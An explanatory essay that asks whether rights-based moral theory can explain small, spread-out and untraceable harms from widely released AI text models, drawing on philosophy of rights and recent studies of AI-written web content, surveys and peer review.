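# Can rights-based ethics account for diffuse harms from widely released AI systems?

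## Rights, diffuse harms and AI releases: the basic ideas

Rights-based ethics is a family of moral views that explain many wrongs as one party's failure to respect another's right. Theft, assault and broken promises fit this pattern well because each has a particular victim and, at least in principle, a particular culprit.

Some harms from AI systems released to millions of people fit this pattern much less well. Suppose that a text model makes fraud a little cheaper to commit and the web a little less reliable (researchers have begun to measure such effects on the web). Everyone bears a small part of the harm, and nobody can show which model caused which loss. Whether the company failed to respect anyone's rights depends partly on what a right is.

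### Claim-rights and directed duties

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* (2005, revised 2025) says that A has a claim-right that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. Its example is an employee who has done her month's work and so has a right to her wages. The employer's duty is a directed duty, because the employer owes it to a particular person and wrongs her by breaching it. The scheme goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld in the 1910s. In *Legal Rights and Moral Rights*, the legal philosopher Kramer (2025) stresses that the claim-right logically entails the duty and the duty logically entails the claim-right. A "right to a trustworthy web" that put nobody under a duty would therefore not be a claim-right.

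People who say that a company has a right to release its product usually mean what Hohfeld called a liberty, rather than a claim-right. They mean that the company has no duty not to release it. But if anyone holds a claim-right against the release, the company owes that person a duty not to release the product, and to that extent it lacks the liberty.

Some duties have no direction, meaning that they are owed to no one in particular. Affluent people may have a duty to give to charity, for example, without owing the money to any particular person. A rich person who gives nothing then does wrong but wrongs no one in particular, whereas an employer who withholds wages wrongs the employee, who can expect an apology and compensation. A careless AI release might be wrong only in the way that failing to give to charity is, and then rights would not explain why it was wrong.

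*Rights* recounts a dissenting view from Cornell, who argued in 2015 that a liar can wrong someone who overhears the lie and is harmed by acting on it, even though the liar owed that person no duty of honesty. If Cornell is right, readers misled by a false page written for somebody else might have a complaint without having had a claim-right. Most philosophers assume that such a complaint requires a claim-right.

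### What rights are for, and how much they weigh

Philosophers have long disagreed about what a right does for the person who has it. On the interest account, it protects some part of the holder's well-being. In Joseph Raz's version, which philosophers cite most, someone has a right if an aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for holding another person to be under a duty. It is hard to say which interests are sufficient. A woman whose husband holds the winning lottery ticket has a strong interest in the payout, but the lottery owes her nothing. Other rights seem to need more support than their holder's interest can give. Raz traced a journalist's right to protect sources to the general public's interest in independent media, and Frances Kamm objected that, if so, the journalist's own interest is not sufficient. Damage to shared information raises a similar problem, because the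 public as a whole has a great deal at stake but each member has rather little.

On the choice account, usually called the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. H. L. A. Hart described the right-holder as "a small scale sovereign". The owner of a computer, for example, may let others use it or forbid them. This control explains why consent matters so much. The account has more trouble explaining the rights of infants, who control nobody's duties but surely have a right not to be tortured, and rights that nobody can give up, such as the right not to be enslaved. Diffuse harms raise another problem, because if everyone slightly affected by a release had this kind of control over it, any one of them could forbid it.

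Rights restrict what people may do to bring about more good overall. Robert Nozick called them side constraints on the pursuit of goals, and Ronald Dworkin compared them to trumps. In *Some Ruminations on Rights*, Thomson (1977) describes an aspirin that would do Alfred some good but belongs to Bert, who does not want Alfred to have it. The good it would do does not by itself justify giving it to Alfred. Rights also restrict what people may do to reduce the total number of breaches of rights. Suppose a villain will kill five people unless you kill Charles. Thomson holds that you may not kill Charles, even though doing so would mean fewer killings. By the same reasoning, if releasing a text model breaches someone's right, the hours it saves its users do not by themselves justify the release.

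Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, distinguishes two uses of the word "right". In the first, a right is a weighty consideration that usually prevails but is occasionally outweighed. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two, but it might be permissible to kill one innocent person to save a very large number. In the second, saying that someone has a right states the conclusion reached after everything has been weighed, so it makes no sense to ask whether the benefits outweigh the right. Brink accepts both uses and regards the first as primary.

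### Infringement and violation

The first use allows for acts that go against a right without being wrong. Thomson says that people infringe a right when they bring about what its holder had a right against, and violate it when they also act wrongly in doing so. In her example, a child will die without a drug, the only supply is in a locked box on your porch, and you are out of town. People who break the box open and give the child the drug infringe your property rights but don't violate them. Thomson argues that you still had those rights, since the rescuers must afterwards at least offer to pay some of the cost. She sees no reason why they would owe you anything if you had no right to the contents of the box.

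*Specifying Absolute Rights* (Shafer-Landau 1995) defends the rival view that rights have built-in exceptions and that no one ever justifiably infringes one. Its main case, taken from Joel Feinberg, is a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to stay alive. On Shafer-Landau's view, the owner never had a right that covered such an emergency, so the hiker infringed nothing. Critics reply that this leaves the hiker with no reason to apologise or pay. Shafer-Landau answers that the owner's interests still count morally where they fall short of a right, and can explain what the hiker owes.

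The choice between the two views matters when a release does a lot of good but ruins a few people. Thomson's distinction lets us say that the company infringed the victims' rights but acted permissibly, and that it owes them something. On the rival view, the company could still owe them something, but not because it had infringed their rights. On Thomson's terms, we also can't infer that an act was wrong just because it went against someone's right, which is reason enough to distinguish infringement from violation.

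### Three kinds of diffuse harm

"Diffuse harm" covers three kinds of harm, and air pollution is a familiar example of all of them. Statistical harm is a small added chance of serious harm for each of many people. Smoke from a power station, for example, slightly raises the chance of lung disease for everyone downwind, so some people will fall ill, but nobody can say who. Aggregate harm is either slight for each person and large only when added up, like the dirt the smoke leaves on every window, or it falls on something people share, like a town's view. Untraceable harm is harm that nobody can tie to one agent's act, even afterwards. When the air carries fumes from hundreds of chimneys and exhausts, a doctor can diagnose lung disease without being able to say whose smoke caused it. A single source can produce all three kinds at once.

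Machine-written text can do the same to the shared information supply (the web pages, research, news and records that people rely on to learn what is true). It can help fraudsters, who will ruin a small number of unknown people, and it can waste a little of every reader's time. It often circulates with no sign of which model wrote it.

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) draws the environmental parallel for AI law and separates harm to an individual, harm to a collective (the sum of what its members suffer) and harm to society, which goes beyond any such sum. A biased facial recognition system wrongs each person it leads the police to mistreat, and these wrongs add up to a collective harm to people of colour. It also harms society, because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Aggregate harm includes both the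 sum and the damage to what people share, and it matters which of the two a complaint is about.

Smuha also explains why people rarely challenge such harms legally. AI systems are opaque, so people may not notice a harm or be able to show what caused it. The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a case. People may also consent to a practice because it benefits them, which leaves third parties exposed to harm. A person can still have a right when these obstacles make it impractical to enforce.

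A harm may even be too small to violate a right at all. The philosophical paper *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* defines an injury as the breach of a duty that someone has a right to have performed. By this definition, someone who bumps into you while hurrying down the street doesn't injure you. The bump affects one of your most important interests, your bodily integrity, but does so little damage that it would be absurd to call it a breach of duty. Someone in the Alps who calls out to a friend and sets off an avalanche that no one could reasonably have foreseen breaches no duty either. Because this test considers one person's setback at a time, it can exclude every part of a harm that is very large in total.

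The same paper separates two components of an injury, the harm (a setback to someone's interests) and the wrong (disrespect for that person's standing as an equal). Compensation can repair the harm without addressing the wrong. On this account an injury requires both, so a rights theorist can't rely on a wrong alone when the harm to each person is tiny.

### Hosted models and published weights

Releasing a model means making it available to the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of options. Some models stay entirely inside the company. Others are available through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to the model. With open-weight models, anyone can download the weights, the mathematical parameters the model uses to turn inputs into outputs, and run the model on their own computers.

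A company that learns its model is causing harm can do much more about it if it hosts the model than if it has published the weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can watch for abuse, cut off a user, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Anyone who has a copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on, and the developer may never know. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* this stops many casual misusers, but determined ones can find copies elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2026 of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" for models with dangerous capabilities. Publishing weights also has benefits, because it lets researchers test the model independently and lets speakers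 of languages with few digital resources adapt it to their needs.

In late 2025, Google removed its model Gemma from AI Studio, a hosted service, after the model produced a false claim about the US senator Marsha Blackburn. Google kept Gemma available to developers by API, as Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) describes. In a letter, Senator Blackburn's office (2025) rejected the removal as a remedy and said more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. The removal did not affect the downloaded copies, however many there were. The harm was not diffuse, since the senator could point to a named victim, a false statement and the model that made it.

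The contrast between the two kinds of release has limits. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish releasing a model from giving people practical access to it, which also takes computing power and skill. A free hosted chatbot may well reach more people than weights that need expensive hardware. A company can also stop a hosted model from producing more text, but it can't take back the text already on other people's websites, so even a hosted release has partly irreversible effects on the shared information supply.

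Developers and regulators often judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a substantial total over successive releases. The corresponding measure for harm is the marginal difference, which is the harm that occurs with a release minus the harm that would have occurred without it. This difference can be far smaller than the harm in which the model plays a part.

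### An invented case

In this invented example, five companies have released similar text models in a community of 100 million people. The round numbers keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of real harms. Together the models give each person a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing their savings to AI-written fraud, or 100 expected victims a year. Each person also spends an extra ten minutes a year sorting through poor text because of the models. One company's release accounts for a fifth of each harm. If that company had not released its model, its rivals' models would have caused 90% of its share anyway.

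| Per year | All five models | One company's share | Its marginal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fraud victims | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Added risk for each person | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50 million |
| Time lost by each person | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Time lost by the whole community | 16.7 million hours | 3.3 million hours | 333,000 hours |

The company's 20 million users each save five hours a year, or 100 million hours in total. Rivals would have replaced 90% of that benefit too, so the marginal benefit is 10 million hours, or half an hour per user. The release saves thirty hours for every hour lost, whether we count the company's whole share or only its marginal difference. This comparison leaves out the savings that fraud victims lose, and at least 80 million people bear the added risk without using this company's model. Investigators cannot trace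 any of the frauds to a particular model.

Suppose one of the fraud victims says the company violated her rights. Her claim has four requirements. She must be a holder of the right herself, and not only the public at large. There must be a breach, which means that adding one chance in five million to her risk, or taking two minutes of her year, went against that right without justification. The company must be a duty-bearer, even though five companies released similar models and the other four would have filled most of the gap if this one had held its model back. And she must prove that this company failed her, even though nobody can say which model wrote the message used to take her savings.

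## What AI-generated text has done to shared information so far

The invented case assumed that AI models make the web slightly worse for everyone who uses it. Researchers now have fairly good estimates of how much text on the real web AI has written or edited, but they know much less about how that text affects readers.

### How much of the web AI has written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent studies, sampled 5.1 million pages dating from 2019 to 2026 from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies large parts of the web. In August 2026, about 24% of pages had text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

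Programs that detect AI text flag some human writing by mistake and miss some AI writing. If a detector flags a share F of all pages, wrongly flags a share E of the human ones and catches a share C of the AI ones, then

true share = (F − E) / (C − E).

If a detector flags 30% of pages, and it wrongly flags 5% of human pages and catches 70% of AI ones, the estimated share of AI pages is (30 − 5)/(70 − 5), or about 38%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They measured how often their two detectors wrongly flag human text by running them on pages from before 2022, when nearly every flag had to be a mistake, and used collections of texts of known origin to measure how much AI text the detectors catch. The main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, so they corrected different kinds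 of page separately.

AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most linked-to sites, such as Harvard's and the Internet Archive's, compared with 27.5% on the least linked-to sites, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. Government sites had far less of it (5.8%) than .com sites (29.5%). Russell and colleagues, whose work Visokay and colleagues cite, found signs of AI in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly at small local papers. AI text probably makes up less than 24% of what people read, because the sites with the most of it are the ones few others link to. The 24% estimate also leaves out most big social media platforms and pages with under 500 characters of text, so it doesn't cover individual posts and reviews.

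The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower figure. Of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI. The share rises to 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because that group excludes older pages that AI could not have written. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these are not a random selection.

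Differences in language don't explain why Pew's 10% is so far below 24%. The gap is wider when both figures cover only English pages, for which Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8%. Both teams took their pages from Common Crawl and used the same detector, Open Pangram. Pew didn't correct for the detector's mistakes, but doing so would probably not close the gap. If the detector caught 72% of AI pages, as it did on one of Visokay and colleagues' test collections, and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, the correction would raise Pew's 10% to about 13%. Pew also ran a commercial detector on 62,370 of its pages and got similar totals.

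The choice of pages may matter more. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters, which removed 42% of the pages in the archive, whereas Pew describes no such minimum. The teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page. It is unclear how much of the gap these choices explain.

Two other studies counted websites instead of pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published sites from the Internet Archive and found that, by mid-2025, about 35% were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) counted a site only if a language model had written most of its prose with little human input, and found that 20.9% of sites archived in the first seven months of 2026 met this stricter test.

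He and colleagues call this a lower bound, because their detector misses text from the newest models. It caught none of the test sites they made with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector did much better on new AI text, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000. They also entered 10,000 how-to questions into Bing in 2025. For 44% of the questions, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly AI-written site.

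| Researchers | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
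| He and colleagues | Mostly AI-written sites, January to July 2026 | 20.9% |
| He and colleagues | Mostly AI-written sites among Bing's how-to results, 2025 | 13.6% |

### Whether readers are worse off

A page can contain AI text without harming anyone. Visokay and colleagues used AI tools to edit their own paper for readability, so by their definition it would count as containing AI text. To find out whether the web has got worse, Dolezal and colleagues tested six effects that people fear.

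They sampled newly published sites for each of 33 months, from August 2022 to May 2025. For each month they estimated how much of the text came from AI and measured six other things, including how similar the sites were in meaning, how positive they sounded and how many false claims they made. Then they checked whether these measurements rose or fell with the amount of AI text. To count false claims, they had a language model pick out up to five checkable statements from each site, and 50 human fact-checkers looked for evidence for and against them.

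The team found evidence for two of the fears. In months with more AI text, the sites were more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and more positive in tone (0.56). Across all months, AI sites were 33% more similar to one another than other sites were, and they scored about twice as high for positive tone. The team found no significant correlation between AI text and false claims (−0.19), uniform writing style, padding or a lack of links to other sources. The 853 people it surveyed were more pessimistic. Most agreed that they were running into false information more often, and 83% agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing.

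The result on false claims is only partly reassuring. With so few monthly samples, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.5 and 0.16, so a strong relationship between AI text and false claims is unlikely, but a weak one is possible. A wrong date in a film review also counts the same as a wrong dose in medical advice.

The two positive results have a different weakness. AI text increased over the whole period, so anything else that rose during those months would correlate with it. Comparing AI sites with other sites avoids that problem, but the two groups may differ in other ways. He and colleagues found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of mostly AI-written sites and only 59.9% of the rest, and sales copy tends to be cheerful whether a person or an AI writes it.

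The loss of variety is the finding that best fits the idea of aggregate harm. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which story ideas from AI raised the least creative writers to the level of the most creative and made no difference to the best. No group of writers did worse, but the stories became more alike. Someone who reads just one of these stories loses nothing, so any loss is to the collection as a whole. This leaves open whether anyone can have a right to a varied collection.

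### The cost of checking

Many institutions have relied on the effort that writing takes. A carefully tailored cover letter, for example, used to show that an applicant really wanted the job. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 kinds of writing that AI has made easy to produce, including insurance claims and letters to elected officials.

The best evidence comes from Cui, Dias and Ye's study of 5 million cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 51%, but the correlation between how tailored a letter was and callbacks fell by 51%, and employers paid more attention to past work. Each applicant had a good reason to use the tool, yet the letters became less useful to employers. Applicants with little past work to show probably lost the most.

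Academic reviewers face a similar problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools make it much easier to write papers that solve or make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such a paper may well be correct, but it still takes up reviewers' time, and its authors may be unable to answer questions about it. The organisers now limit each author to five papers and require a video in which an author explains the work.

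Other conferences have grown just as fast. ICLR, a machine learning conference, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year. Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) reports that AAAI, an AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice the previous year's number, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Reviewers almost never get paid, and much of the work falls on students and junior researchers. Some of this growth probably reflects AI's popularity as a research subject, so the totals overstate the effect of AI-written papers.

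The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has capped how many each person may submit, as Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*. Some journals do less. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes three papers that arrived for review within two months and seemed substantially AI-written. All three journals required authors to disclose their use of AI, but the disclosures were missing or incomplete. The editors declined to act on Munger's concerns, which were based on how the papers read, and that is weak proof in any single case.

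AI also contaminates surveys, which supply much of what the public knows about itself. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, a 2026 paper, reports two findings by Westwood. AI agents got past 99.8% of the usual checks for inattentive respondents, and over a third of respondents on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, admitted using language models to write open-ended answers. In two surveys on Prolific, *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) identified 49 answers with the same telltale structure and only superficial personal detail. (Dolezal and colleagues recruited both their survey respondents and their fact-checkers through Prolific.)

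Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors readily catch simple uses of a chatbot but do little better than chance against an agent that plays one invented person throughout. Such agents still leave traces in their behavior across a survey, and combining several of these traces improved detection. In the experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), blocking copy and paste to prevent chatbot use lowered the quality of answers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks that had problems with data quality long before chatbots.

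Suspicion about AI-generated text can harm people who write their own work. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues, who recount the case, warn against treating a detector's score as proof of who wrote something.

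Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues that synthetic text, images and video push societies towards believing either convincing fakes or nothing at all, including true evidence. In both cases people and institutions need more resources to establish what happened, which Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax". Ferrara cites individual cases, such as a Hong Kong employee who transferred large sums after a video meeting with fabricated colleagues, but does not measure whether people trust information less than before. Dolezal and colleagues likewise suggest that readers may start to discount everything online, but they have not tested this.

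### Model collapse

A few years ago, many researchers worried more about how AI-generated text would affect future AI models than about how it would affect human readers. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models get worse when each generation trains on text from the one before, a process they called model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output makes little sense. In their main experiments, however, machine text largely replaced human text at each step. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models avoided collapse when machine text was added to the original human text, which is closer to how the web grows.

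Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether collapse could still occur when the machine text comes from many developers' models. So far, newer models have been more capable, as STOC's problem with AI-assisted papers shows. But developers select and filter their training data, so more capable models don't prove that the web is as good a source as it used to be.

### From a release to a reader

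He and colleagues found 18 mostly AI-written sites whose advertising income goes to a single account. Each covers one narrow topic, such as eggs, and credits every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together they have more than 290,000 posts.

Suppose a reader looks up how long eggs keep and finds a wrong answer on a site like these. Several parties helped to put it there:

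1. A developer released a language model.
2. Another company may have built the model into a product, such as the website builders that Wix and B12 sell.
3. The site's owner used the model or the product to produce thousands of posts, and sold advertising beside them.
4. A search engine listed the page. In tests by He and colleagues, Bing ranked mostly AI-written sites almost as high as others, with a median position of 12 against 11.

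The link to one developer usually disappears at the third step, when the owner publishes the text. Before then, the owner or the product's maker normally knows which model wrote it, and a developer that hosts its model may have a record of the output. If the owner ran downloaded weights, the developer never had a record. The published page rarely names the model, and detectors like those in these studies estimate whether AI wrote a text but don't identify whose model wrote it.

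Even researchers who generate the text themselves can lose track of its source. After Wix overhauled its website builder in September 2026, He and colleagues found that their detector no longer recognised any of the sites they made with the builder, and they could not see what Wix had changed. In everyday use, site owners can also switch models between posts, or rewrite the output until nobody can tell which errors came from the model and which from the owner. This makes causation hard to prove in court.

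Even if the text were traced to one model, the site's owner and the company running the search engine could also be blamed, because they made their own decisions. Some owners don't seem to be writing for readers. He and colleagues describe 32 near-identical sites with generic articles and no advertising. All of them link to customers of a Russian network that sells links to raise search rankings.

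### What people gain

AI also makes writing easier for people who used to struggle to publish anything. Dolezal and colleagues mention help for people who write in a second language or have limited literacy, summaries of complicated documents, and translation into languages with little material online, but they did not measure any of these benefits. Some of the AI text on small sites may come from hairdressers and roofers who could never afford a copywriter. Some of the extra papers at STOC presumably contain results that nobody would otherwise have found yet.

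AI-generated text often benefits some people while making more work for others. A site owner saves the cost of a writer, but readers spend longer deciding whether to trust the page. When a researcher uses AI to finish a paper sooner, an unpaid reviewer has one more to check. Many people are both readers and writers, though, so it is hard to say who is worse off overall.

### What nobody has measured yet

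Researchers have measured how much AI-generated text there is, how the meaning and tone of new sites have changed, and how fast conference submissions have grown. They infer from this that AI caused much of the growth in submissions, which is plausible because the growth was so sudden. There is much weaker evidence that readers have lost trust or that a less varied web leaves them worse off.

None of these studies measured how much time an ordinary reader loses to poor AI text, so there is no real figure to replace the invented ten minutes a year. None of them counted the people who lost money because AI had made fraud cheaper. AI generated 51% of spam by April 2025, according to one finding Narayanan collects, but spammers may have just stopped writing it themselves, which wouldn't necessarily change the number of victims. The studies also don't estimate how much of the web's AI text came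 from any one company's model, or how much of it other models would have produced if the company had never released its own.

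## Small losses to many people: who holds the right?

In the invented case, one company's text model costs each of 100 million people two minutes a year, or 3.3 million hours in total. A claim-right needs a holder. A single reader can certainly hold rights, but has lost only two minutes. The public has lost a great deal of time, but it isn't obvious that the public can hold a right. (The fraud victims have lost much more than time, and their complaints depend on when imposing a small risk violates a right.)

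### Raz's test

Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, a chapter of *The Morality of Freedom*, holds that an interest gives someone a right only if it can justify a duty. For a reader of the web, the argument goes like this:

1. The reader has an interest in finding reliable pages without wasting time.
2. This interest must give somebody else, such as an AI company, a reason to protect it.
3. The reason must be strong enough to create a duty. It might be good of the company to save readers time without the company owing it to them.
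4. Performing the duty must make a significant difference to the reader's interest.
5. The opposing considerations, such as the cost to the company and its users, must leave at least one duty standing. If they defeat every duty the interest might support, there is no right. If they defeat only some, the right exists and supports the others.

One person's interest in a shared good is rarely strong enough to justify a duty to provide it. Suppose a town could make its main square quiet by moving a busy road. Each resident would benefit a little, but the work would cost millions and lengthen other people's journeys. No single resident's interest in quiet could justify a duty to move the road. However, according to *Rights and Participatory Goods* (Morauta 2005), Raz thought it merely "unlikely" that individuals have rights to public goods, which are open to everyone and which one person can use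 without leaving less for others.

Raz accepts that there are trivial rights, so a small interest can still support a right. Whether it does depends on how the interest compares with the burden of the duty. A duty to withhold the model clearly fails, because it would save one reader at most two minutes a year (12 seconds, once rivals had filled the gap), while the company's users would lose 100 million hours. A duty to take some easy precaution, such as closing accounts that mass-produce junk articles, does much better at the fifth step. It may fail at the fourth, because even a perfect precaution can't save one reader more than two minutes a year.

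Preda (2024), in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons*, objects to the order of these steps. Because the weighing comes first, a drowning child has no right to be rescued by a bystander if the rescue would be too great a burden on the bystander. Preda finds it more plausible that the child always has the right and that the bystander sometimes justifiably infringes it. The same objection applies to the company, because on Raz's test it may owe readers nothing for the two minutes they lose if its model is very useful, but might owe them something for the same loss if the model is useless.

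Morauta relaxes the test in another way, by letting other people's interests help to justify a right. A parent who cares for a severely disabled child may have a right to financial support from the government partly because the support also helps the child. Similarly, each reader might have a right to a cheap precaution because it would help 100 million people. But the parent also has a large interest of her own in the support. A reader's two minutes add almost nothing to the case for the precaution, so it is hard to see why a company that neglects it wrongs that reader in particular.

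### Goods that people can only enjoy together

The philosophers Jeremy Waldron and Denise Réaume also doubt that individuals have rights to some shared goods, but because of the kind of good involved rather than the size of anyone's interest in it.

Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, distinguishes collective, public and common goods. A collective good, such as national security, takes many people to produce. A public good, such as street lighting, benefits many people at once. A common good, such as the conviviality of a party, is one that people can only enjoy with others. Waldron argued that a common good has worth for the members of a group considered together, so no individual's interest alone can support a right to it. Marmor replies that a convivial party is good for the guests, not for the party. Something can be good for a person even if they need other people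 to enjoy it.

Réaume's argument concerns what she calls participatory goods, such as friendship and team games, which people produce and enjoy by taking part. She concluded that if anyone has a right to such a good, a group must hold that right. An individual right would give other people a duty to join in, which would often be far too demanding. It would sometimes also be self-defeating, because a friendship that someone enters out of duty is hardly a friendship.

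Morauta thinks this goes too far. A tired trumpeter may owe it to the rest of a jazz trio to turn up and improvise, and the music may be just as good. People can also have a right to take part in an activity if others are willing, as with the right to marry. Such a right doesn't oblige anyone else to take part.

Réaume did not extend her argument to every public good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, she thought individuals could have rights to clean air, because each person breathes it separately and benefits whether or not anyone else does. An industrialist who seriously pollutes a town's air might then violate each resident's right.

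Most of the benefits of the shared information supply, like those of clean air, can be enjoyed by one person alone. Someone who wants to know how long eggs keep benefits from an accurate page even if nobody else reads it. Réaume's argument therefore leaves room for an individual right to reliable information, although the reader's interest still has to pass Raz's test. The people in the polluted town have a stronger case under that test because their lungs are at stake.

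Other parts of the information supply are participatory. A public debate needs more than one person, and it works better if people accept some of the same facts. A literary culture needs many writers and readers. If AI text makes writing less varied, as the similarity between AI sites suggests it might, part of the loss may be to participatory goods like these. Marmor sees a moral problem with a right to such goods. Since a culture flourishes only if people value it, a right to a flourishing culture would give others a duty to value it. People can't reasonably ask their neighbours to love unusual novels, though they can reasonably ask a company to stop flooding a bookshop with near-copies.

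### Rights held by groups

If no single reader has a strong enough interest to hold the right, perhaps all the readers hold it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of this idea.

In the corporate version, the group holds the right as a single body. This works best for groups with members, rules and a way of making decisions. The philosopher Peter French contrasted such organisations with mere collections of people, like those at a bus stop. Web readers are much more like the people at the bus stop. A conference like STOC is an organisation and could perhaps complain about a flood of papers on its own behalf, but it couldn't complain on behalf of everyone who uses the web.

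In the collective version, the members hold the right jointly, and the group needs no moral standing apart from theirs. Raz set three conditions for such a right: people's interests must justify a duty, they must have those interests as members of a group that shares a public good, and no single member's interest can be enough to justify the duty. The encyclopedia's example is a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest can't oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the interest of all its pedestrians might. They need only share that interest to hold the right, without having an organisation or a common identity.

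The 100 million readers could hold a right in the same way. But the company's 20 million users also share an interest, and theirs is thirty times as large in total. The users' interest probably doesn't give them a right to the model, since few people think the company would wrong them by never releasing it. It still counts against the readers' right, because Raz weighs an interest against opposing considerations before concluding that there is a right.

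Whether the readers have a right then depends on much the same totals as a cost-benefit analysis. Raz accepts this, writing that there is "nothing essentially non-aggregative about rights". For anyone who thinks rights limit what people may do for the sake of a better total, this removes much of the point of having rights.

A joint right is also hard to exercise. If readers hold it only together, one reader can't waive it or settle a complaint for everyone else, so some public body would probably have to act for them.

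In *Right‐Based Moralities*, the next chapter of the book, Raz concludes that some fundamental moral duties do not derive from rights. A company could have such a duty to protect the information supply. Like the duty to give to charity, it might be a real duty that the company owes to nobody in particular.

### Whether to add up the minutes

Philosophers disagree about whether many small claims can ever outweigh a large one. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, introduces this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Most people would save Ann, however many headaches there were. But if the others faced permanent paralysis of their legs, many people would say they should come before Ann if there were enough of them.

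Partial aggregation, which Rüger calls limited aggregation, adds up only claims that are serious enough compared with the one on the other side. It therefore doesn't imply that enough headaches outweigh Ann's death, as always adding claims does, or that Ann comes first even if a million people would otherwise be paralysed, as never adding them does.

Suppose a regulator can either spare everyone in the invented community the loss of two minutes or protect one person's savings. Suppose also that losing those savings is as bad as losing 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work. A regulator who always adds claims will spare the community, because its combined loss of 3.3 million hours is as bad as about 167 people losing their savings. A regulator who never adds claims will compare one reader's two minutes with 20,000 hours and protect the savings.

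Partial aggregation gives the same answer as never adding, but for a different reason. In the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's version, we discard every claim that is too weak to be relevant to the strongest claim competing with it, then add up the rest. A weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it would be allowed to put it ahead of the stronger one. You may save yourself from paralysis rather than save a stranger's life, but you may not let a stranger die to spare yourself a headache. Nobody may let a stranger lose their savings to gain two minutes, so the regulator discards each reader's claim before adding anything up. The total of 3.3 million hours is therefore never counted, and the total wouldn't be counted if there were ten billion readers either.

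Things other than protecting someone's savings might also compete with the minutes. The table adds three comparisons between the time a release saves and the time it causes people to lose. All three leave out the fraud victims, and the last two change the invented case.

| Choice | Never add | Always add | Partial aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare everyone two minutes, or save one person's savings | Save the savings | Spare the minutes | Save the savings |
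| Release costs everyone two minutes and saves each user five hours | Release | Release | Release |
| Release costs everyone two minutes and saves each user six minutes | Release | Hold back | Hold back |
| Release costs 100,000 people 33 hours each and saves each user five hours | Hold back | Release | Release |

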